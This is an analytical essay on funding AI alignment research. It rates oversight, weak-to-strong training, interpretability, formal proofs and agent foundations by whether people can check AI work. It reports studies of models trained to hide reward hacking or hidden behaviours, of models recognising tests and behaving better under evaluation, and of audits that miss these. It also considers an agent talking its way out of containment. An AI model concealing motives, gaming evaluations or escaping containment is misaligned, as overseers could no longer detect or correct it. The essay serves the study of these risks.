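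### Assistants that check other assistants

In Leike's account, recursive reward modelling applies assisted judgement level by level. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, so developers can train an assistant for these tasks on ordinary human ratings. People can judge level-two tasks with the level-one assistant's help, and their verdicts train a level-two assistant. That assistant helps people judge level-three tasks, and so on. For example, a critic may need a complicated test case to prove that a program has a bug. If people can't tell whether the test case is right, they need another assistant to look for errors in it.

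Leike hopes that machines will do all the intellectual work of evaluation and that people will only have to say what they want. By his account, level two provides alignment research with no flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out. He agreed with an audience member that even this would help a great deal.

But people still have to judge correctly at every level, and mistakes can carry upwards. Suppose a task needs three levels of checking, each check is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and any one error makes the final verdict unsound. If the errors are independent, about 14 per cent of final verdicts will be unsound.

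A harder problem is knowing when an assistant's work has moved beyond what people can check. Leike worried that a model might recognise the level of a task better than its trainers do. It could then behave well on tasks they can judge, but not necessarily on the rest. He said he did not know how to prevent this. He also observed that human institutions seem to be worse at evaluating work at the higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example.

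### Putting the answers back together

Critique, debate and recursive reward modelling all replace a hard judgement with smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these remain fuzzy. For example, to assess whether a new AI system is scheming, somebody might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different model that was deliberately misaligned. Experts may disagree about that even after a good debate. Breaking the task up is still useful if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

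Somebody then has to combine the answers. Debate works well for this when the argument is a deduction, since the conclusion follows if every step is correct. A safety assessment is different because its parts are probabilities, and their errors may be correlated.

People can correctly judge how likely each claim in an assessment is to be true and still not know how likely it is that all of them are true, because that also depends on how the claims are related. If there are ten claims and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the claims are always either all true or all false, about 35 per cent if they are independent, and zero if exactly one is false in every case, though not always the same one.

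Comparing the claims two at a time wouldn't show whether they are independent as a group either. When two fair coins are tossed, for example, there are three facts: how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can depend on one another in the same way.

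Engineers who write safety cases have proposed drawing networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. This makes the assumptions visible, but people still have to decide what to draw. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new results. Researchers would score the condensed version by how well another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would have fewer results to combine, but a condensed version could score well by preserving a mistake that all the original papers share. There is not yet an accepted method for combining the results, so better critics alone won't produce a reliable safety assessment.

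### Learning more than the teacher knows

Weak-to-strong training doesn't try to improve the judge. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure. Researchers measure how well a small trained model does a task, which sets the weak baseline, and have it label new examples. They train a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and train a copy of it on correct answers to set the strong ceiling. The measure of success is

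performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline).

If the baseline is 60 per cent, the result 75 and the ceiling 80, the gap recovered is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and a negative value means it did worse.

A model can score highly on this measure and still perform poorly. In this example it gets a quarter of its answers wrong. The score also depends on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues use the same measure to report that debate recovered 45 per cent of a gap. Their solver reached 74.7 per cent accuracy with a critic, against 72.6 without one and 77.3 when they trained it on correct answers. If they had used the weak judge's accuracy of 66.7 per cent as the baseline instead of 72.6, the figure would have been 76 per cent.

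In the original experiments, a GPT-4-level student trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the gap. This is surprising because the student is trained only to match the teacher's labels. One explanation is that the student already acquired the ability when it learned to predict text, and the labels only show it which ability to use. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this with theory and simulations. It finds that even an informative teacher can't make up for earlier training that didn't prepare the student for the task, and that training in overly large steps destroys the benefit.

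A student model that fits its teacher's labels too closely will also copy the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large-scale studies in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the gain from weak-to-strong training. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that confidently wrong labels do far more damage when the student faces conditions unlike those in its training, and proposes learning when to trust the teacher.

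The kind of mistakes the teacher makes probably matters a great deal for alignment. The student can still learn the correct pattern if the teacher mislabels one example in ten at random, but if the teacher mislabels every example of a certain kind, the student may learn that consistent error too. Human errors on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise are systematic by definition. One remedy from the 2023 work rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, so that its answers can depart from bad labels. They can then also depart from good labels, and people who can't judge the task wouldn't know which had happened.

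Still, this line of work is a partial hedge against the premise. It could succeed even if people are bad judges of the final product, because it relies on the student generalising beyond them. But checking whether the student has done so raises the same problem, because researchers can calculate the gap only where they have correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn whatever they do measure, and nobody can score the new tests to find out.

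They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about generalisation to predict it without checking, or get better at evaluating the real task, perhaps through scalable oversight. Until then, weak-to-strong training might make a system safer without anyone being able to show it. The extra safety would be valuable if developers were going to deploy the system anyway, but it wouldn't help them decide whether they should.

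### More work for the same judges

Automated alignment research starts with a question, computing power and a way to judge the results. AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and report what they find, and the output may be anything from a training method to a safety assessment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a set-up in which nine agents work in separate computing environments and share findings through a forum. They submit predictions to an outside server, which has the correct labels and returns a score, the performance gap recovered. People can therefore tell whether the score went up without following the agents' reasoning.

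The agents' best methods far outscored those of human researchers on that test but gave no clear gain in a trial at production scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers reduced ten kinds of measurable misbehaviour. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They also argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let automated research spread to problems that can't be scored automatically. Until someone finds one, people have to judge the work on those problems.

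The value of automation therefore depends on the judge more directly than that of the other two lines. Suppose agents submit N pieces of work. As before, g is the share that is sound, and a and b are the judge's chances of accepting sound and flawed work. If accepting a sound piece brings a benefit v and accepting a flawed one does harm c, the net value is

N × [gav − (1 − g)bc].

Weak-to-strong training aims to raise g, and scalable oversight aims mainly to lower b. Automation raises N, which multiplies the term in brackets, so if that term is negative, automation makes the loss larger.

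In the earlier illustration, half the work was sound and the judge accepted 90 per cent of the sound work. Suppose each accepted flawed result does three times as much harm as a sound result does good. If the judge accepts 10 per cent of flawed work, the average submission does net good equal to 0.30 of a sound result. If the judge accepts 50 per cent, the average submission does the same amount of net harm. A hundredfold increase in research multiplies the total good or harm by a hundred. If an accepted flawed result does a hundred times as much harm as a sound result does good, which isn't extreme for a safety assessment, then accepting even 1 per cent of flawed work does slightly more harm than good overall.

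A reasonable reply is that developers could ignore research they can't judge and lose only the money they spent on it, so automation would at worst be useless, not harmful. But judges would have to know which work is beyond them, and someone in a race between companies would have to turn down a reassuring result. The formula also treats each piece of work separately, so it could underestimate the harm from a flaw that many pieces share.

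### What each line is worth in each scenario

The ratings below are judgements about how much each line of research could contribute to safety with enough funding. They do not account for what others already spend.

| Line of work | Wide scenario | Partial scenario | Failure scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | High: the tools let people check nearly all the work that matters | High: the tools bring difficult technical work within reach and help to show where checking stops | Low: judges miss most important flaws even with good tools |
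| Weak-to-strong training | Low: people with help can supply good labels directly | Medium: skills may carry over from measurable work to judgement, but nobody can confirm it directly | Medium: it may work where judging fails, but with even less evidence that it has |
| Automated alignment research | High: people can use most of the extra research | Medium: measurable research becomes cheap, but its meaning for safety remains a human judgement | Low: people can't pick out the sound work, and false reassurance may do harm |

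The medium rating for weak-to-strong training in the failure scenario is the least certain. It assumes that developers may go ahead without good evidence, in which case a method that happens to work is worth having. A funder who expects developers to wait for proof should rate it low. In the wide scenario, the training would still save money on labels, but it would add little safety that people couldn't achieve without it.

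Automated research gets only a medium rating in the partial scenario because someone still has to judge the results, however many experiments are run. Carlsmith would probably rate it higher, since he expects automated experiments to make people better at evaluating conceptual work. If that happened, conditions would move closer to the wide scenario. A funder can account for that possibility when it sets probabilities, but raising the rating as well would count it twice.

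One objection to the low rating for scalable oversight in the failure scenario is that this research aims to improve checking, so it should be worth most where checking is hard. Kenton and colleagues similarly write that methods such as debate are most needed on tasks with no correct answers to train on. The formula partly supports the objection. If oversight research lowers b by d, it adds N(1 − g)cd to the net value. A judge who accepts half of all flawed work has far more room to improve than one who accepts a tenth, and the improvement is worth more as automation increases N.

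But d is the improvement that the research achieves, which may be small even when the need is large. Elasky and colleagues found no gain when the critic knew no more than the judge and the judge didn't check the critic's claims. They also cite a 2025 study of several oversight methods, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

"Hard to check" can mean that people fail to check the work without help, or that they fail even with the best tools anyone could build. Oversight research is most valuable when people fail alone but succeed with tools, which is true of much of the work in the wide scenario and the technical work in the partial one. In the failure scenario, people mostly fail even with tools, so the objection doesn't justify a high rating for oversight research there.

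Some oversight research is worth funding before anyone knows which of the three scenarios is true, because unaided reviewers can look equally unable to check AI work in all of them. If judges with well-designed tools kept missing planted flaws, and missed more of them as the models improved, a funder would have a reason to stop paying for automated research that relies on those judges.

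## Interpretability, formal guarantees and agent foundations

If people can't reliably judge what AI systems produce, a funder may prefer safety research that doesn't depend on their doing so. Interpretability would let developers examine the system that did the work as well as the work itself. Formal guarantees would leave much of the checking to a machine. In agent foundations, people would do the central thinking themselves. Advocates often present these lines of research as insurance in case AI work can't be checked. But each still depends on someone's judgement, and it offers little insurance if that judgement is as hard as the one it replaces.

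### Reading a model's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute its next word. Anyone who could read the activations might learn that a model was hiding something even when its answers looked perfect. This would be process-focused evidence. But anyone who claims to have read the activations has to show that the reading is correct and leaves out nothing important.

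Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to score such readings without a human judge. They make two extra copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original, and measure success as

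fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. After some preliminary training on summaries, the copies started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that the second copy can use the text, but the text may still be false. The two copies could develop a private code that a human reader would misunderstand. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. It is harder to establish that the explanations are complete. At a score of 0.7, 30 per cent of the variation is unexplained, and nobody knows whether that part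 matters for safety.

Some claims in the explanations are easy to check because they concern the passage given to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that further training didn't reduce it. One explanation named a particular historical source when the passage was about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more often right than details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. These rules are useful to readers, but the researchers derived them from claims about the text, and they may not hold for claims about what the model is planning, which nobody can look up.

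Researchers can test some of those claims by changing the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, had the second copy turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the explanation described something the model used.

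For safety, a more important question is whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe this directly, so they compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. Signs of awareness in the explanations generally rose and fell as expected, although some of the changes from rewriting were small enough to be noise. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports these signs on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers trust these figures for comparing one test with another, but not as estimates of how often a model believes it is being tested.

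They also tried the method in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find this motive, which explained dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it could use the new method and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools.

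That is a large improvement, but an audit this weak can't clear a model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit would find such a motive 15 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers the chance only to about 17.5 per cent. Repeating the audit helps if the misses are random, but not if the auditor keeps missing the same thing. A discovery would be decisive. At this level of reliability, interpretability can therefore give a developer reason to stop, but it can't provide the evidence of safety required for a safety case.

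### When nobody planted the answer

In the auditing game, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it there. Two other projects from 2026 give reasons to interpret such successes cautiously.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time, with ten guesses allowed. The best tool had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0 per cent without reading activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average with some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

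Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools surfaced accurate evidence that the investigator failed to use, because it seldom consulted the tool, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. With these tools, the bottleneck was using the evidence rather than extracting it from the model. The study did not test natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published three months later.

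Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did include them, and looked at behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software searches ordinary conversations for odd responses, then edits the prompt to find out what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

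The researchers then gave other AI models the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these models could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved predictions by models from any of the three companies tested. The tools' readings usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language explanations explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

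Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because, after the training that plants them, the model's activations contain traces of things the prompt never mentioned. A natural behaviour tends to come from something already in the prompt, so nothing stands out. They also revisited the best-known case in which the explanations had helped diagnose a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues argue that an AI model could have guessed this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious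 reason to understate their usefulness.

A defender of interpretability could reply that the test was unfair, since anyone can learn what an edit does by making it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a stand-in. Developers most want these tools for questions that no experiment can settle, which leaves no correct answers to score against. But if a tool adds nothing where its readings can be checked, there is little reason to trust it where they can't be. It might still be good at detecting test awareness in a model and poor at showing whether that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

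Interpretability therefore depends more on whether AI work can be checked than its reputation as insurance suggests. The natural language explanations are AI work, and the model that writes them is a copy of the one under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy may be honest even if the original isn't, because its training rewards it for including everything in the activation. The auditing game gives this some support, since they built the tool from a model that had learned to conceal its motive, but a more capable model might conceal more. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, and a long conversation contains thousands of activations, so developers would probably need another AI system to read the explanations. Somebody would then have to judge that system's summary.

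### A proof and what it is about

A formal guarantee has three parts: a model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of what the system must do there, and a proof that it does. A machine can check the proof without understanding its purpose.

For example, a greenhouse controller might halve the difference between the actual and the desired temperature every hour. In the model of the world, the weather can push the temperature off by at most one degree an hour. The specification requires that the difference never exceed two degrees. If the difference is d now, it will be at most d/2 + 1 an hour later. If d is at most 2, so is d/2 + 1, so a greenhouse that starts within the limit stays within it forever. Testing could not show this, because tests can cover only a finite number of hours.

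If a heatwave adds three degrees in an hour, the proof remains valid, but the greenhouse could be four degrees too hot. The plants could also die from humidity, which the specification doesn't cover. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal either problem.

The verification premise holds about as strongly as it could for the proof itself. The checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so even a hostile producer far more intelligent than any human cannot get a bad step accepted. People have to trust only the checker and the axioms. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann extends the idea to systems too complicated for a proof by hand. An AI can search for a certificate, such as a quantity that never rises as the system runs, and a much simpler program can confirm that it is valid.

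Wentworth doubts that formal verification helps with most of what people want. In a reply to readers of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app and getting back a large amount of C code. Formal verification software could in principle check whether the code does what he asked and whether it has security holes. But he expects that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to state it. He also thinks a security expert would be very suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

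In his other example, which involves no programming, an AI system gives him what it claims is a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, according to his own long-term values. He can't tell whether to believe it, because the proof must start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct. Even if a machine confirmed every step, he still wouldn't know whether the refrigerator was the best one for him.

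A reader objected that this isn't a hard problem in the computer scientist's sense, because Wentworth hasn't posed a computational problem. Counting the solutions to a logical formula is very hard, but we can state the task exactly and describe a slow method for doing it, which nobody can do for "the best refrigerator for me". The objection is right, and it makes the difficulty worse for formal guarantees, because faster computers and cleverer proofs can't help until someone states the problem.

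Still, some specifications are much simpler than the things they describe. To specify even an intricate sorting program, it is enough to say that the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which engineers ran software proved correct, including the core of an operating system, on real machines such as a helicopter with people aboard. The software held up under sustained attack. Engineers haven't used such software more often largely because the work of writing proofs grew so quickly with the size of the system.

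AI is changing how much work that takes. Ammann's reading list includes a 2025 paper in *Nature* on an AI system that writes machine-checkable proofs for Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Anthropic has since reported that an unreleased version of Claude improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. If a model writes such a proof in machine-checkable form, mathematicians can accept the theorem without being able to follow the argument. They only have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it means what they think it means.

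Mathematics is unusually favourable in this respect, because mathematicians have already agreed on what their terms mean. An AI system might prove a theorem about "harm" or "deception", but somebody would have to decide whether the formal definition matched the ordinary word. More capable provers won't settle that, and may make it more pressing by producing many more proofs whose definitions people need to examine. Ammann makes a similar point about the programme's own tools: as machines take over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme therefore pays for tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. This is scalable oversight applied to a document that is shorter than a whole code base and easier for people to judge, though they could still miss what the specification leaves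 out.

### A limit on universal certificates

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that better tools can never provide a full certificate of alignment. The argument supposes, generously, that somebody has found an exact mathematical definition of alignment. Even so, no procedure for checking it could have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
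- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal gives a separate argument for each way a procedure could fall short. One argument is about computation. A simple neural network divides its inputs into regions and treats each one differently. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Earlier researchers showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Some language models can in principle run any program, given unlimited working space, and a theorem that extends the halting result rules out any general method for checking them.

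Another argument is that a procedure that runs in limited time can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems might agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is convincing for testing but less so for proof. The greenhouse argument covers infinitely many hours without trying any of them, and a procedure that reads a system's design can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs in the same way.

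The remaining argument, about internal structure, appears to contain a mistake. If a developer swaps two neurons in a network and adjusts the connections to match, the internals change but every output stays the same. Agarwal infers that a procedure can't tell apart two systems that always give the same outputs, and assumes that one of them could be aligned and the other not. But Agarwal also assumes that alignment depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs. These two assumptions contradict each other. Most of the evidence for the first assumption concerns systems that behave alike during training and differently afterwards. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end anyway. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have looked the same in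 training but would have gone to the coin's new position, so the two agents don't always give the same outputs.

The conclusion holds despite the mistake, because any one of the arguments would be enough to show that no procedure can have all three properties, and the computational argument rests on established results. Agarwal's further claim that alignment faces three independent barriers does not hold. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who acknowledges that the individual barriers were already known and presents how they fit together as the new contribution.

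For a funder, the requirement of generality matters most. Agarwal's result rules out a procedure that recognises every aligned system, but few people need one. A judge can reject any system whose makers can't demonstrate its safety, just as a judge who wants a program that halts can reject one that is hard to analyse. Developers can also design a system so that a proof is possible, as the engineers did for the helicopter. The result doesn't rule out a guarantee for a system designed this way.

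Agarwal agrees that giving up one of the properties leaves useful options, though each has a drawback. Developers can limit a guarantee to a certain range of inputs, but then somebody has to ensure that the system never receives any others. They can allow much more computing time, which works for networks of moderate size and simple specifications but not for systems that can run any program. Or they can accept a statistical result. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. A system that people use a million times a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is a less safe assumption if the model can recognise tests.

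Agarwal starts from the view that no agreed mathematical definition of alignment exists and that further research won't produce one, because alignment refers to human values that can't be written down completely. This premise is more troubling than the paper's theorem. If it is right, a formal guarantee can cover particular properties of an AI system but can't establish that the system as a whole is safe.

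### A programme that changed course

The largest test of this approach described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It started in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer, led it at first and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann is the programme director.

ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals against a formal model before they are carried out. The guarantee would have covered the behaviour of the AI system itself, at least within a defined task.

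ARIA has since given up much of that plan. Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme cancelled its work on training specialised models and moved the £18 million set aside for it into general tools for formal modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, events had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

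The applied work now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that will defend systems in this way. The next deadline is 31 October 2026. By May, there was no money left to allocate to the tooling work.

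This looks like a sensible retreat to problems with manageable specifications. Engineers can say fairly precisely what it means for a program to keep an attacker out of protected memory. The same methods could help keep an AI agent inside the computer its developers assigned to it. Such a barrier would work the same way whatever the agent's aims were, so it would be valuable even if nobody could verify them. But the guarantee covers only the ways out that its designers modelled, so a guarantee about memory wouldn't stop an agent from persuading an employee to release it.

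The programme still depends on AI being somewhat trustworthy. Ammann writes that its methods shouldn't require blind trust in AI agents, but that the agents can contribute more if they are more aligned and reliable. An agent can't get a false proof past the checker, but it can write a specification that is subtly too weak, or prove things about a version of the software that nobody is running. Ammann lists the second problem among the open questions, because a regulator who receives a proof needs reason to believe it covers the product on sale.

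### Knowing what to look for

A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggested requiring AI systems to prove their alignment work correct, and likened this to Dalrymple's agenda. The reader thought that if this worked, it might be safer to delegate theoretical research than experiments. Someone would first have to decide what the proofs should be about, which researchers in agent foundations want to work out.

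Their case starts from Wentworth's worry about people who delegate without knowing what to pay attention to. Another reader compared such a person to a customer with only a vague idea for an app. The customer can ask the programmer how the app works and realize it isn't what they wanted, but still not be able to say what they do want. A good programmer will raise questions the customer would never have thought of. That is fine if the programmer is honest, but it makes the customer depend on the expert whose work they are supposed to judge.

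People who do the research themselves avoid part of this problem. A reader of the same post observed that people can stay within what they understand when they produce work, but must deal with whatever they are given when they judge someone else's. A human theorist can therefore develop an account of goals or deception one step at a time, without having to evaluate an argument that no human could have produced.

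Wentworth's research programme, on what he calls natural abstractions, shows what such an account might look like. He wants to know when two minds that learn about the same world must end up with the same concepts. If this is nearly always the case, an AI system would probably have a concept of "human" much like ours, and researchers could look for it. If it is rarely the case, the system might understand an instruction to protect humans quite differently from how we meant it.

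A simplified version of a theorem that he developed with David Lorell gives a condition under which concepts must agree. Two photocopies of a letter, each with its own random specks, illustrate it. Anyone can read the text from either copy alone. If a description M accounts for everything the two copies have in common, then someone who knows M can learn nothing more about one copy from the other. Any such M must determine the text. Otherwise, someone who knew M but was unsure of the text could read it from the first copy and so learn something new about the second, which contradicts the condition on M. Two observers can describe the letter in very different ways, but if both descriptions account for everything the copies share, both contain the text.

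The proof is short enough to check in a minute, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent the observers are. That is rare in alignment research, where most results concern today's models. The theorem also gives researchers something specific to look for, namely information that many separate parts of the world reveal independently.

It is much harder to judge how much this matters for AI safety. The theorem assumes that both observers assign the same probabilities to what they see, and the simplified version requires exact independence, which real data seldom has. More importantly, nobody has shown that "human" or "harm" resembles the text of a letter. People disagree about what counts as harm in ways they don't disagree about what a letter says. Agent foundations has the same difficulty as formal guarantees. Anyone with the training can check the mathematics, but deciding whether it describes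 the right thing still takes judgement.

Critics would add that the work has few empirical tests, so a theorist can spend years refining a definition that turns out not to matter, whereas an engineer whose method fails finds out within days. The programme does make some predictions. If natural abstractions are common, models that different developers train on similar data should form similar internal concepts, which interpretability researchers could look for. But finding such concepts in today's models wouldn't show that the ones important to safety will survive in much more capable systems.

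The slow pace of this research may be the greater problem. Even cryptography, where people constantly built and broke ciphers, took many years to mature. ARIA had to rewrite its plans within about two years because AI had advanced faster than it expected. A theory of agency that took twenty years would come too late to guide the development of the first very capable systems, unless governments slowed that development.

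A defender of agent foundations can answer that slow work should start early, and that a theory can be useful before it is complete. Experimenters could use a single good definition to decide what to measure, or researchers could use it to choose a better property to guarantee formally. Christiano's point that people recognise good definitions more easily than they invent them still counts against paying humans to find one. Agent foundations is therefore worth most to a funder who thinks people would choose badly among definitions that AI systems proposed. That funder also has the separate problem of choosing between theorists.

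### How much protection each line gives

These ratings have the same basis as those for the earlier lines of work.

| Line of work | Wide scenario | Partial scenario | Failure scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | High: people can tell good explanations of a model from bad ones, and safety cases need the evidence | Medium: researchers can measure tools on planted behaviour, but have to judge what readings mean elsewhere | Low: people misjudge the explanations too, although an alarm that they can confirm may still stop a deployment |
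| Formal guarantees | Medium: proofs add certainty about software that people could mostly check in other ways | High: proofs secure the computers that AI runs on and extend the work people can rely on | Medium: proofs of simple specifications still hold and can help to contain an AI system, but not to establish its aims |
| Agent foundations | Low: AI systems can propose definitions and people can recognise the good ones | Medium: a good definition could turn a matter of judgement into one of proof, but may come too late | Medium: people can do the work without judging AI research, but success is unlikely in time |

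Interpretability is the hardest area to justify as insurance, because its rating falls as the premise weakens. Someone who expects the tools to improve greatly might rate it higher in the partial scenario. The best reason for doing so is that researchers can measure progress by planting behaviours and counting how many they find. The strongest argument against a higher rating is Karvonen and colleagues' result, in which tools that succeeded on planted behaviour added nothing on behaviour that arose naturally.

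The medium rating for formal guarantees in the failure scenario assumes developers will run their systems inside the barriers that engineers prove secure. If commercial pressure leads them to give AI agents free access to the internet and to company systems, the proofs will protect very little.

Wentworth would presumably rate agent foundations high in the failure scenario, since he sees little else that could work there. The table gives it a medium rating because a large benefit with a small chance of arriving in time is worth about as much as a likely but modest one. The rating should be higher for a funder who expects governments to slow AI development, which would give theorists more time.

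Formal guarantees and agent foundations can also fail together. A proof that an AI system is aligned, rather than merely contained, needs a definition of alignment, which researchers in agent foundations are trying to find. If a funder backs both in the hope of such a proof, both grants depend on someone finding that definition. Work on containment doesn't share that risk, because engineers can already specify much of what a secure computer must do.

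## Governance and slowing development

Several of the ratings so far, including those for agent foundations, depend on how much time researchers have. Governance spending is meant to give them more. Its supporters argue that it is worth funding whether or not people can check AI work. If they can't, restraint may be the main protection left, and if they can, they still need time to do it.

How long development would need to be delayed depends heavily on whether people can check AI work. If they can, they could make good use of a six-month delay. Otherwise, they still wouldn't know which of the extra research was sound, and development would need to stop until something else changed.

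### What the time would be for

Carlsmith wants capability restraint, deliberately holding back the development of more capable AI, alongside automated alignment research. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of still more capable ones. In the other, safe access to capable systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones. If AI drives the first loop while the second depends on scarce, slow human work, the humans will probably run out of time, unless the problem needs only a little of that work. Restraint slows the first loop, and automated research speeds up the second. Carlsmith worries that a large amount of restraint, such as a sustained global pause, will be hard to achieve. With only a small amount, he thinks success depends heavily on automation.

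He also considers the possibility that no amount of alignment research at the level of top human experts would be enough. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence, or first enhance human researchers, for example by emulating a human brain on a computer. He supports careful work on enhancement but thinks it may need more restraint than anyone can secure. Even in this case, automated research could produce evidence of the danger that helps persuade governments to act. The dispute about checking affects this use of AI research less than most, because people can often confirm a demonstrated failure even when they couldn't confirm that a system is safe.

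Others would put most of the money into halting development. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he still fears that researchers won't have enough time to learn by trial and error before AI reaches human level. If alignment has to work the first time and nobody can check beforehand whether it will, more research of any kind is a poor substitute for stopping.

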